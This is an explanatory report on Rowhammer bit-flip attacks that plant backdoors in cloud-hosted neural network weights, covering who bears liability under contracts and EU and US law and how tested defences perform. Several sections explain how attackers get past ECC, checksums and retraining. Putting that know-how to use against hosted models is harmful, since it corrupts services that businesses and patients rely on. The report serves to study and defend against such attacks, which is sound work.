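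The case also shows how easily a cloud provider can be blamed for a customer's failure, since the two were hard to tell apart from outside. Modal Labs, a cloud company, said the agents had accessed its systems too. Hugging Face then amended its report to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was sound and that the weak point had been a service run by one of Modal's customers.

The business would probably blame its own model for errors caused by a backdoor in memory. A model that is 99% accurate and answers a million requests a day makes about 10,000 mistakes a day without any attack. Ten triggered requests from a fraudster would raise the total to about 10,010, and the business might notice those ten only because each cost it money.

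When the provider's engineers investigate a wrong answer, the stored file matches its hash and a fresh copy of the model gives the right answer, so they may attribute the mistake to a temporary fault or a change in the software around the model. Even a log of the original input and answer would show only that the running copy behaved differently from the clean one, and a failing chip can also cause that.

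The missing evidence is split between the cloud provider and the business using the model. The provider may have records of memory errors and of which customers shared the machine, but it doesn't know what the model should have answered. The business does, but it can't see the hardware or who else was using it. Nobody will compare the two sets of records unless the business complains and the provider takes the complaint seriously. By then, the provider may have deleted its logs or reassigned the machine.

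A business that can't show that an attack took place will struggle to claim compensation from the provider, and an insurer that covers cyberattacks may ask for the same proof. If neither pays, the loss stays with whoever first suffered it.

### What the contracts cover

AWS divides security between itself and its customers in what it calls a shared responsibility model. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", which includes the buildings, the hardware and the software that isolates customers from one another. Customers are responsible for "security in the cloud", which includes their data, code and access settings. Google and Microsoft divide the work in similar ways.

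A Rowhammer attack would involve both the provider's and the customer's responsibilities. Only the provider can replace the faulty memory, which it owns, but the wrong answers come from the customer's model and only the customer is likely to check them. Even though the provider is responsible for the memory, it may not have to pay for all the losses caused by its failure.

The standard terms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure generally limit the provider's liability to about twelve months of the customer's fees. They also exclude lost profits and most other indirect losses. If the lender pays $2,000 a month to host its document checker, it could recover at most about $24,000. If the backdoor leads to $500,000 in bad loans, the lender bears at least $476,000, even if it proves the provider was at fault. Large customers can negotiate higher limits, and some countries' laws do not let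 a company limit its liability for gross negligence.

Providers also promise service credits when a service is down for too long. A backdoored model answers every request on time, so customers would not receive those credits. They might receive them after a cruder attack that keeps crashing the GPU.

The person whose name the fraudster used never signed the contract between the provider and the lender, so it does not bind them. They can make a claim against the lender. In some countries they might also have a claim against the provider, but they would first have to find out that the provider was involved.

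### European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system. The article mentions poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components, among other attacks. Changing a model's answers by flipping bits of its weights in memory fits the general description, although the article does not name bit flips.

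The Act puts this duty on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. This is usually the business that deploys the model, or its supplier, and rarely the cloud company that hosts it. The developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with companies that supply services used in it, specifying the information and help they will give. The developer could use that agreement to ask a host about its memory protections.

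An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until those dates, regulators cannot use Article 15 to punish a developer whose served model has been backdoored. After that, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for most companies the higher figure applies. The fines go to public authorities, so a person harmed by the model gets none of the money.

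The Act leaves out some of the most discussed cases. Its high-risk list covers systems that judge whether a person can repay a loan but excludes those that detect financial fraud, so the lender's payslip checker might not count as high-risk. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval rules.

Compensation comes from other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including any cybersecurity requirements.

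Several of the Directive's rules would help a patient whose injury followed from a backdoored diagnostic tool:

- The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively hard to prove, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.
- The manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because a hacker also contributed to the harm.
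- The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the patient.

These rules ease the problem of attribution, but the patient must still give the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the manufacturer cannot disclose logs that nobody kept. Both sides could also argue about whether a model is defective if it was sound when the developer delivered it and a fault in rented memory later let someone change it. The manufacturer might claim that nobody could have known of the weakness, but researchers have published work on Rowhammer for more than a decade.

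The cloud company might also be liable. The Directive treats some digital services as components of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without them. A service that runs a diagnostic model could qualify, at least where the manufacturer chose the service. No court has yet decided the question for a model host.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The lender could not use it to recover its bad loans, and an applicant whose loan the model wrongly refused could not claim under it either.

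### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity rules since March 2023 for new applications for approval of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A cloud-hosted tool that looks for tumours in scans would normally be such a device. Its manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after the product goes on sale, and a list of the device's software components. The manufacturer must also show that it has processes to keep the device "and related systems" reasonably secure, and provide updates when it finds serious flaws.

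"Related systems" could plausibly include the server that runs the model, so a manufacturer would have to consider its cloud host before applying for approval. The list of software components would help less, because it covers programs and libraries but not which memory chips the host uses or whether error correction is on. The manufacturer would have to ask the cloud company, which could later move the model to different hardware.

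Manufacturers must also report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they have information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. If a hospital sees a missed tumour as an ordinary error and does not tell the manufacturer, the manufacturer will not file a report.

Section 524B lets the FDA refuse or act against an insecure product, but it gives patients no right to compensation. An injured patient would have to sue under state law, and the defendant would most likely be the hospital, the doctor or the manufacturer. If the cloud company's memory was the cause, the defendant that paid could try to recover the money from the cloud company, subject to any limit in its contract.

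## Tests of defences

A bit-flip backdoor needs co-location, vulnerable memory, knowledge of the weights and a way to get a triggered input to the model. Removing any one of these stops it. Researchers have mostly tested defences that change the model itself, sometimes against attacks that ruin accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. The evidence for measures that keep tenants apart comes mainly from how the hardware works rather than from tests.

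### Keeping tenants apart

A dedicated machine keeps other customers off the hardware, so it protects against attacks from them even if its memory is weak. It does not stop a malicious program that arrives another way, such as in a software package the customer installs. A business that only buys answers from a hosted public model cannot choose a dedicated machine, because the host decides what else runs on the same hardware as the model.

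GPUHammer predicts that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which partitions a card between customers, would block its attack, but does not test the attack on a partitioned card. Partitions come in fixed sizes, so a customer may pay for memory it doesn't use. The Ampere workstation cards on which Rowhammer has worked, such as the A6000, do not offer the feature. To rent those cards safely, a provider has to give each one to a single customer at a time.

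Software can do something similar in main memory. ZebRAM leaves unused guard rows between the rows that hold data, which slows the machine. RIP-RH and Citadel keep different programs' memory physically apart, and Citadel uses 7.2% more memory on average. Abumandour and colleagues expect all three to stop any Rowhammer attack from one program on another, including their own CoarseHammer, though they did not test this. CATT and SoftTRR protect only the operating system's kernel and page tables, so a model's weights would remain exposed.

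### Does confidential computing protect integrity?

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software cannot read. The customer can also verify which software the machine started with, but that check does not detect bits that flip after startup.

All the main products protect secrecy. Their protection against altered memory varies:

- AMD's SEV-SNP stops the host's software from writing to a customer's memory or swapping its pages. It keeps no check value that would expose a bit flipped by an electrical fault.
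- Intel's TDX can store a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of memory and stop the virtual machine if the data no longer matches. Random damage would pass this check about once in 268 million times. Providers can also run TDX in a mode without these values.
- NVIDIA's H100 blocks outside access to the memory on its own package but does not encrypt it. In this case a customer is safe from neighbours mainly because it gets the whole GPU.

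Even without a check value, encryption makes a backdoor much harder to plant. These systems encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and flipping one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. An attacker trying to double one weight in a full-precision model would instead replace four weights with random values. A random 32-bit number has a magnitude of 2 or more about half the time, so at least one of the four would be that large in 15 cases out of 16, and often far larger, which would probably ruin the model. In an 8-bit model, the flip would randomize 16 weights, which might have little effect. These predictions are based on how the encryption works, as none of the backdoor papers tested an attack on encrypted memory.

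### Error correction and refresh

Server memory with error correction (ECC) typically stores eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, so a module needs an eighth more memory. ECC corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two. Flipping only one bit is a disadvantage for OneFlip here, because ECC corrects single flips.

The buffer that Tol and colleagues surveyed for *Don't Knock* gives a sense of the difference, although that memory had no ECC. About one cell in 2,800 was weak. Write p for that share and N for the buffer's 32,768 pages. To get past ECC, an attacker needs a weak cell under the chosen bit and at least two more among the other 63 bits of its group. If weak cells are spread evenly, the chance of finding such a page is roughly

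N × p × (63 × 62 / 2) × p²,

or about 0.3%. Without ECC, the attacker was almost sure to find a match. The two extra flips would also have to leave the backdoor working.

Attackers have still defeated ECC. Reading memory takes slightly longer when ECC corrects an error, and in 2019 Cojocar and co-workers used that delay to find weak cells one at a time on servers with ECC, so that they could later flip several together. GPUThor flipped three bits together on a graphics card without being detected. Both attacks cause many corrected errors, so a provider that watches its error logs could move customers off a suspicious machine before the attacker finishes.

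Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC slows NVIDIA workstation cards by roughly 10%. A provider that leaves ECC off therefore saves money but puts its customers at risk.

Other protections try to prevent the flips. Attackers get around target row refresh, the standard protection in DDR4, by hammering many rows at once. Refresh management (RFM) gives the memory extra time to refresh its rows when a program uses part of it heavily. Sims reports that RFM is part of the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards and works better than earlier methods, but that processors with DDR5 memory did not yet use it.

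Moving to DDR5 memory does not guarantee protection against bit flips. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped their attack but reduced speed by about 8%. In 2024, JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, had added per-row activation counting to the DDR5 standard, in which the chip counts how often programs open each row. This requires new hardware, so it cannot protect machines that providers already own.

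### Keeping weights off weak cells

A provider that knows which memory pages have weak cells can avoid storing weights there. Roy and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack, ROBBIN, using ResNet-20 on the Micron module.

| Model format | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, weak pages avoided | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, weak pages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
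| 8-bit | 95% | 62% | 86% | 91% |
| Full-precision | 90% | 49% | 85% | 91% |

The defence removed the whole effect of the bit flips. Only the effect of the trigger remains, and no memory protection can change that.

On the three modules that Roy and colleagues surveyed, avoiding every weak page would leave 0.6 to 4.9 GB out of 8 GB unavailable for weights, depending on the chip. The provider could still use those pages for less sensitive data. Roy and colleagues suggest avoiding only the worst pages, since ROBBIN needs at most 130, but an attacker might then switch to the next-worst. They did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts.

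The provider also needs a complete survey of the cells that hammering can flip, but a new hammering pattern can flip cells that an older one missed. Surveying takes time, though a provider can do it before putting the machine into service.

### Changing the model

Some defences train or store the model differently so that a few bit flips have less effect. Tol and colleagues tested two of them on ResNet-32, a small image classifier. Weight reconstruction spreads the effect of a changed weight over other weights. Piecewise weight clustering trains the model so that its weights gather around two values, which leaves fewer outlying weights to exploit.

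| Defence on ResNet-32 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Weight reconstruction, attacker unaware of it | 32.89% | 91.02% |
| Weight reconstruction, attacker aware of it | 94.04% | 89.51% |
| Weight clustering, attacker preserves accuracy | 43.42% | 89.66% |
| Weight clustering, attacker ignores accuracy | 98.49% | 9.9% |

The figures for the undefended model match those for the attack as planned in software, so the whole comparison was probably simulated. Weight reconstruction stopped working once the attacker planned for it. Clustering was more effective, since the attacker could raise the success rate to 98.49% only by reducing the model to random guessing, which is sabotage rather than a backdoor. But a 43% success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

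Binarisation-aware training goes further, storing each weight as a single bit. A binarised ResNet-32 fills only 65 memory pages, and Tol and colleagues' attack flips at most one bit per page, so it can make at most 65 flips. It used 95 on the ordinary version, and they found that 65 were not enough. They say that binarisation lowers accuracy but do not give a figure. The limit of one flip per page comes from the design of their attack, not from Rowhammer. Roy and colleagues' ROBBIN made 70 flips in 16 pages of an 8-bit ResNet-20, but they did not try it on a binarised model.

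Tol and colleagues only estimated the overhead of two defences that look for altered weights. One of them, weight encoding, was designed to protect a few sensitive layers. Extending it to all of ResNet-34 would add about 834 seconds of computing time and 375 MB of storage, which they call a 446% overhead. That percentage seems to be relative to the size of the full-precision model. Their attack targets 8-bit models, and the 8-bit ResNet-34 takes up only about 22 MB, so the extra storage would be about 17 times the size of the model.

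RADAR, the other defence, stores a checksum for the highest bits of each group of weights and checks the weights against it each time the model runs. An attacker can avoid detection by flipping lower bits. Covering every bit would make ResNet-20 up to 40% slower, by one estimate.

### Tests against an attack on accuracy

Abumandour and colleagues tested two more defences, but against CoarseHammer, an attack that ruins a model's accuracy. Range restriction limits each layer's outputs to the largest values seen during training. It made no difference to CoarseHammer on any of six classifiers, because the 8-bit format already imposed almost the same limits. With much stricter limits, the attack succeeded in 66.5% of runs on ResNet-50, down from 89.8%, and in at least 96.8% of runs on each of the other five.

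This result may not carry over to OneFlip. Its trigger works by pushing one neuron's output far above normal, in a full-precision model with no built-in limit on that output. In the example where the output rises from 0.1 to 10, a cap of 1 would cut the neuron's contribution after the flip from 15 to 1.5. Range restriction is therefore worth testing against OneFlip, though an attacker could then choose a neuron whose output is often high.

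DeepDyve, the second defence, runs a smaller "shadow" model beside the main one. If their outputs differ, the main model runs again, and the system accepts the second result. This can correct a brief fault, but a Rowhammer flip stays in memory, so the second run repeats the error. Tol and colleagues rejected DeepDyve for this reason without testing it.

Abumandour and colleagues confirmed the problem by making 20 bit flips in each of two models, the main one and a shadow model half its size. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96% of inputs but could not restore the right answers. Before the attack, it had raised false alarms on 9% of inputs. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would get 90,000 false alarms daily, making it hard to find ten requests that contained the backdoor trigger.

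### Retraining the model

If the owner changes a model's weights, that can stop attackers who rely on a copy of the old ones. Keeping the weights private also helps, but *What Are the Prerequisites?*, a web page about OneFlip, lists several ways attackers can learn them, including leaked files, insiders and reverse engineering.

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on models that the owner had trained for five more rounds. Their adapted attacker keeps the old triggers and tries the other usable bits in each chosen weight. The table compares the results with those from using the trigger alone on the original model.

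| Dataset | Trigger alone, original model | After retraining, average | After retraining, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.26% | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| GTSRB | 4.57% | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 0.65% | 2.15% | 98.89% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the attacker's best case and conclude that the threat remains after retraining. The averages suggest that retraining is a better defence than they acknowledge. After retraining, the flip adds little or nothing to the trigger's own effect for a typical combination of weight and trigger. One combination still works almost perfectly, but the attacker doesn't know which one because they cannot see the new weights.

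The attacker could flip a bit, send a triggered image and try another bit if the attack fails. But each attempt needs another weak cell in the right place, and the failed flips stay in the model and may damage it. Li and colleagues did not try this search on real memory.

Retraining also reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 81.07% to 79.63%, a far larger loss than OneFlip itself causes. An owner who already retrains to keep up with new data gets the protection without extra work. Retraining would not stop DeepVenom, which attacks during training, or CoarseHammer, which does not need the weights. When Abumandour and colleagues kept retraining six classifiers during a CoarseHammer attack, the accuracy of four still fell to the level of random guessing in every run.

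### Scanning models and filtering inputs

Neural Cleanse, a widely used backdoor detector, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign images to each class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Li and colleagues call OneFlip "practically immune" to such detectors because owners usually run them before deployment, when the model is still clean. This timing argument does not show that Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor in a running model, and Li and colleagues concede that owners could scan during service.

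Li and colleagues claim that SoleFlip, the one-bit attack on quantised models, is resilient to backdoor defences in general. The supplement (Li, 2025) includes patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from a backdoored model, so the team did run that detector.

*Deep TROJ* argues that attacks on the last layer are easier to detect or remove because the defender only has to examine or retrain that layer. OneFlip attacks the last layer, while ROBBIN and *Don't Knock* spread their changes more widely.

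Other methods try to clean a backdoored model. Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, identifies the attacker's class and then removes the backdoor using a small amount of clean data. An owner whose stored file is intact does not need this, because reloading it restores the original weights. Cleaning would be more useful after an attack like DeepVenom, where the owner has saved the backdoor with the model.

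A filter could instead reject inputs that contain a trigger. SentiNet does this using a heat map of the parts of an image that influence the model's answer. Tol and colleagues examined such maps for four images and found that, after the attack, the focus shifted to the trigger in all four. Before the attack, it also shifted there when the trigger covered an important feature, such as a car's wheel, so a filter might reject harmless images. Four images are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Li and colleagues accept that filters could hinder OneFlip and suggest using fainter triggers, but they did not test either idea.

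### Checking the weights in use

Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted fingerprint does not depend on guessing the trigger. A basic check has five steps:

1. On a trusted machine, convert the model into the exact form in which it will run, since a change of number format alters every fingerprint.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, compute a hash of each and store the hashes where other tenants and the serving machine cannot change them.
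3. While the model is running, read each block from the memory that supplies the answers and compute its hash again. For a model on a separate graphics card, this means the card's memory.
4. Compare the two hashes. If they differ, stop sending requests to that copy, keep a record of the damaged block and load a clean copy on another machine.
5. Start again with the first block, and review the answers given since the last successful check.

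A machine that could read and hash 2 GB a second would take about 0.01 seconds to check all of a 23 MB model, the size of an 8-bit ResNet-50, and 70 seconds to check a 140 GB language model. If an attacker flips a bit just after it has been checked, the backdoor stays in use for one full pass; on average, it stays in use for half a pass.

A service that receives a million requests a day receives about 800 in 70 seconds. Checking the large model once an hour would occupy the machine for only 2% of the time, but would let up to 42,000 requests through between checks. Li and colleagues raise both problems, the computing time that frequent checks take and the gap between checks. An attacker with a triggered input ready needs only seconds, so a periodic check of a large model may find the backdoor too late to prevent the fraud, but it would still give the owner evidence that is otherwise missing.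 A weak cell normally flips in one direction only, so an attacker using Rowhammer can't easily put the bit back before the next check, although an attacker with full write access to the memory could.

One way to close the gap is to check data each time the processor reads it. *SILK* (2026) does this for language models on specialised AI chips by hiding the check values inside the weights. The chip withholds its results until the check is complete. On a model with half a billion weights, this made reading the weights 0.41% slower, against 1.95% for a more conventional method. The method requires extra circuits in the chip, so providers cannot add it to GPUs they already own.

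*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to the intermediate results that a language model saves to reuse in later requests. The system hashes each block when saving it and again at every use, and discards the block if the hashes differ. It then recalculates the block from the weights, which are assumed to be clean, so the defence protects requests from one another but does not detect a backdoor in the weights.

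To save time, some defences check only the weights an attacker is most likely to choose. HASHTAG checks sensitive layers, and NeuroPots adds decoy weights. Abumandour and colleagues point out that CoarseHammer needs none of the bits these methods protect. HammerDodger and ObfusBFA make the attacker's bit flips land in the wrong places. This should hinder a backdoor attack, which must flip particular bits, more than CoarseHammer, which can flip almost any bit in its targets.

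Two newer designs are also meant to detect flips while the model runs. *LM-Fix* (2025) is a framework for detecting them in language models and recovering quickly, while *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into AI hardware. A one-bit backdoor would be hard for a performance monitor to detect, because the model carries out the same operations in the same order and only one number is different.

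The fingerprint should also cover the software that runs the model. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Novel Attack for Depleting DNN Model Inference* summarises FrameFlip, a 2024 attack that ruins a model's accuracy by flipping a bit in that software's code. Defences that check only the model did not detect it.

### Why a restart may not remove the backdoor

Hashing the stored file will not reveal a bit flipped in memory, because the attack doesn't change that file. Restarting the model seems safer, but whether it works depends on where the restarted program gets its weights.

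An operating system keeps recently used files in spare memory so that programs can open them faster. The attack in *Don't Knock* flips bits in this cached copy. When a program edits a file, the operating system marks the affected pages as changed, but a Rowhammer flip leaves no such mark. The operating system therefore treats the damaged page as a faithful copy of the disk and, Tol and colleagues explain, keeps supplying it whenever a program opens the file. A customer could restart the model several times and load the same backdoor each time.

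Reloading the model from disk, the case Roy and colleagues describe, restores clean weights and removes the evidence. A provider can force this kind of reload by clearing the cached file, rebooting the machine or starting the model on a different machine with a fresh download. An investigator should save a copy of the weights in use before any of these steps.

The cache can also help a defender. A program that hashes the file on the serving machine will usually read the cached copy, so it may detect a change that the storage service cannot. It would miss a change in the model's private memory or on a graphics card.

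### What a customer's tests can find

Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor because their inputs do not contain the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible patterns in a single position, even if each pixel is only black or white.

A customer who looked instead for the small loss of clean accuracy would need more new labelled images than most customers have. OneFlip lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. For a model that is right 87% of the time, the customer would need about 1.3 million images before that drop was twice the usual variation from chance.

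Comparing answers on a fixed set of images is more sensitive, and comparing the scores for each class with those of a trusted copy would be more sensitive still. In the OneFlip example, the flip raises one class's score by 0.075 on a clean image. This seldom changes the answer, but it is easy to see in the scores. The comparison needs no labels or knowledge of the trigger. None of the attack papers tested it. It would work best on services that return precise scores and on identical hardware and software, since different machines can round numbers differently.

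If only one of ten copies of a model has a backdoor and the platform spreads requests at random, the customer needs 44 test requests for a 99% chance of reaching that copy. A customer who can send requests to each copy separately needs far fewer.

### Measures for providers and customers

Only a provider can change the hardware. It can turn on memory error correction (ECC) and act on the recorded errors, test memory for weak cells before renting it out, and stop sharing graphics cards that have no partitions. It can also have each restart fetch a fresh copy of the model. Keeping memory-error logs and a record of which customers shared each machine would make a later investigation possible.

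A customer that runs its own container can check the model's weights from inside it. On SageMaker, for example, the container could hash part of the model in the background and fail the platform's regular health check if the hash has changed. The customer can also keep a clean reference copy, log inputs and scores, and limit how often one person can resubmit a document. For the most sensitive models, it can pay for a dedicated machine.

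Businesses that only buy answers from a hosted model can't inspect its weights, so they have to ask the host. Useful questions are whether error-correcting memory (ECC) is on, whether other customers share the memory that holds the model, how often the host checks the weights in use, and how long it keeps the records. A customer with enough bargaining power can put the answers into the contract and require notice before the host moves the model to different hardware.
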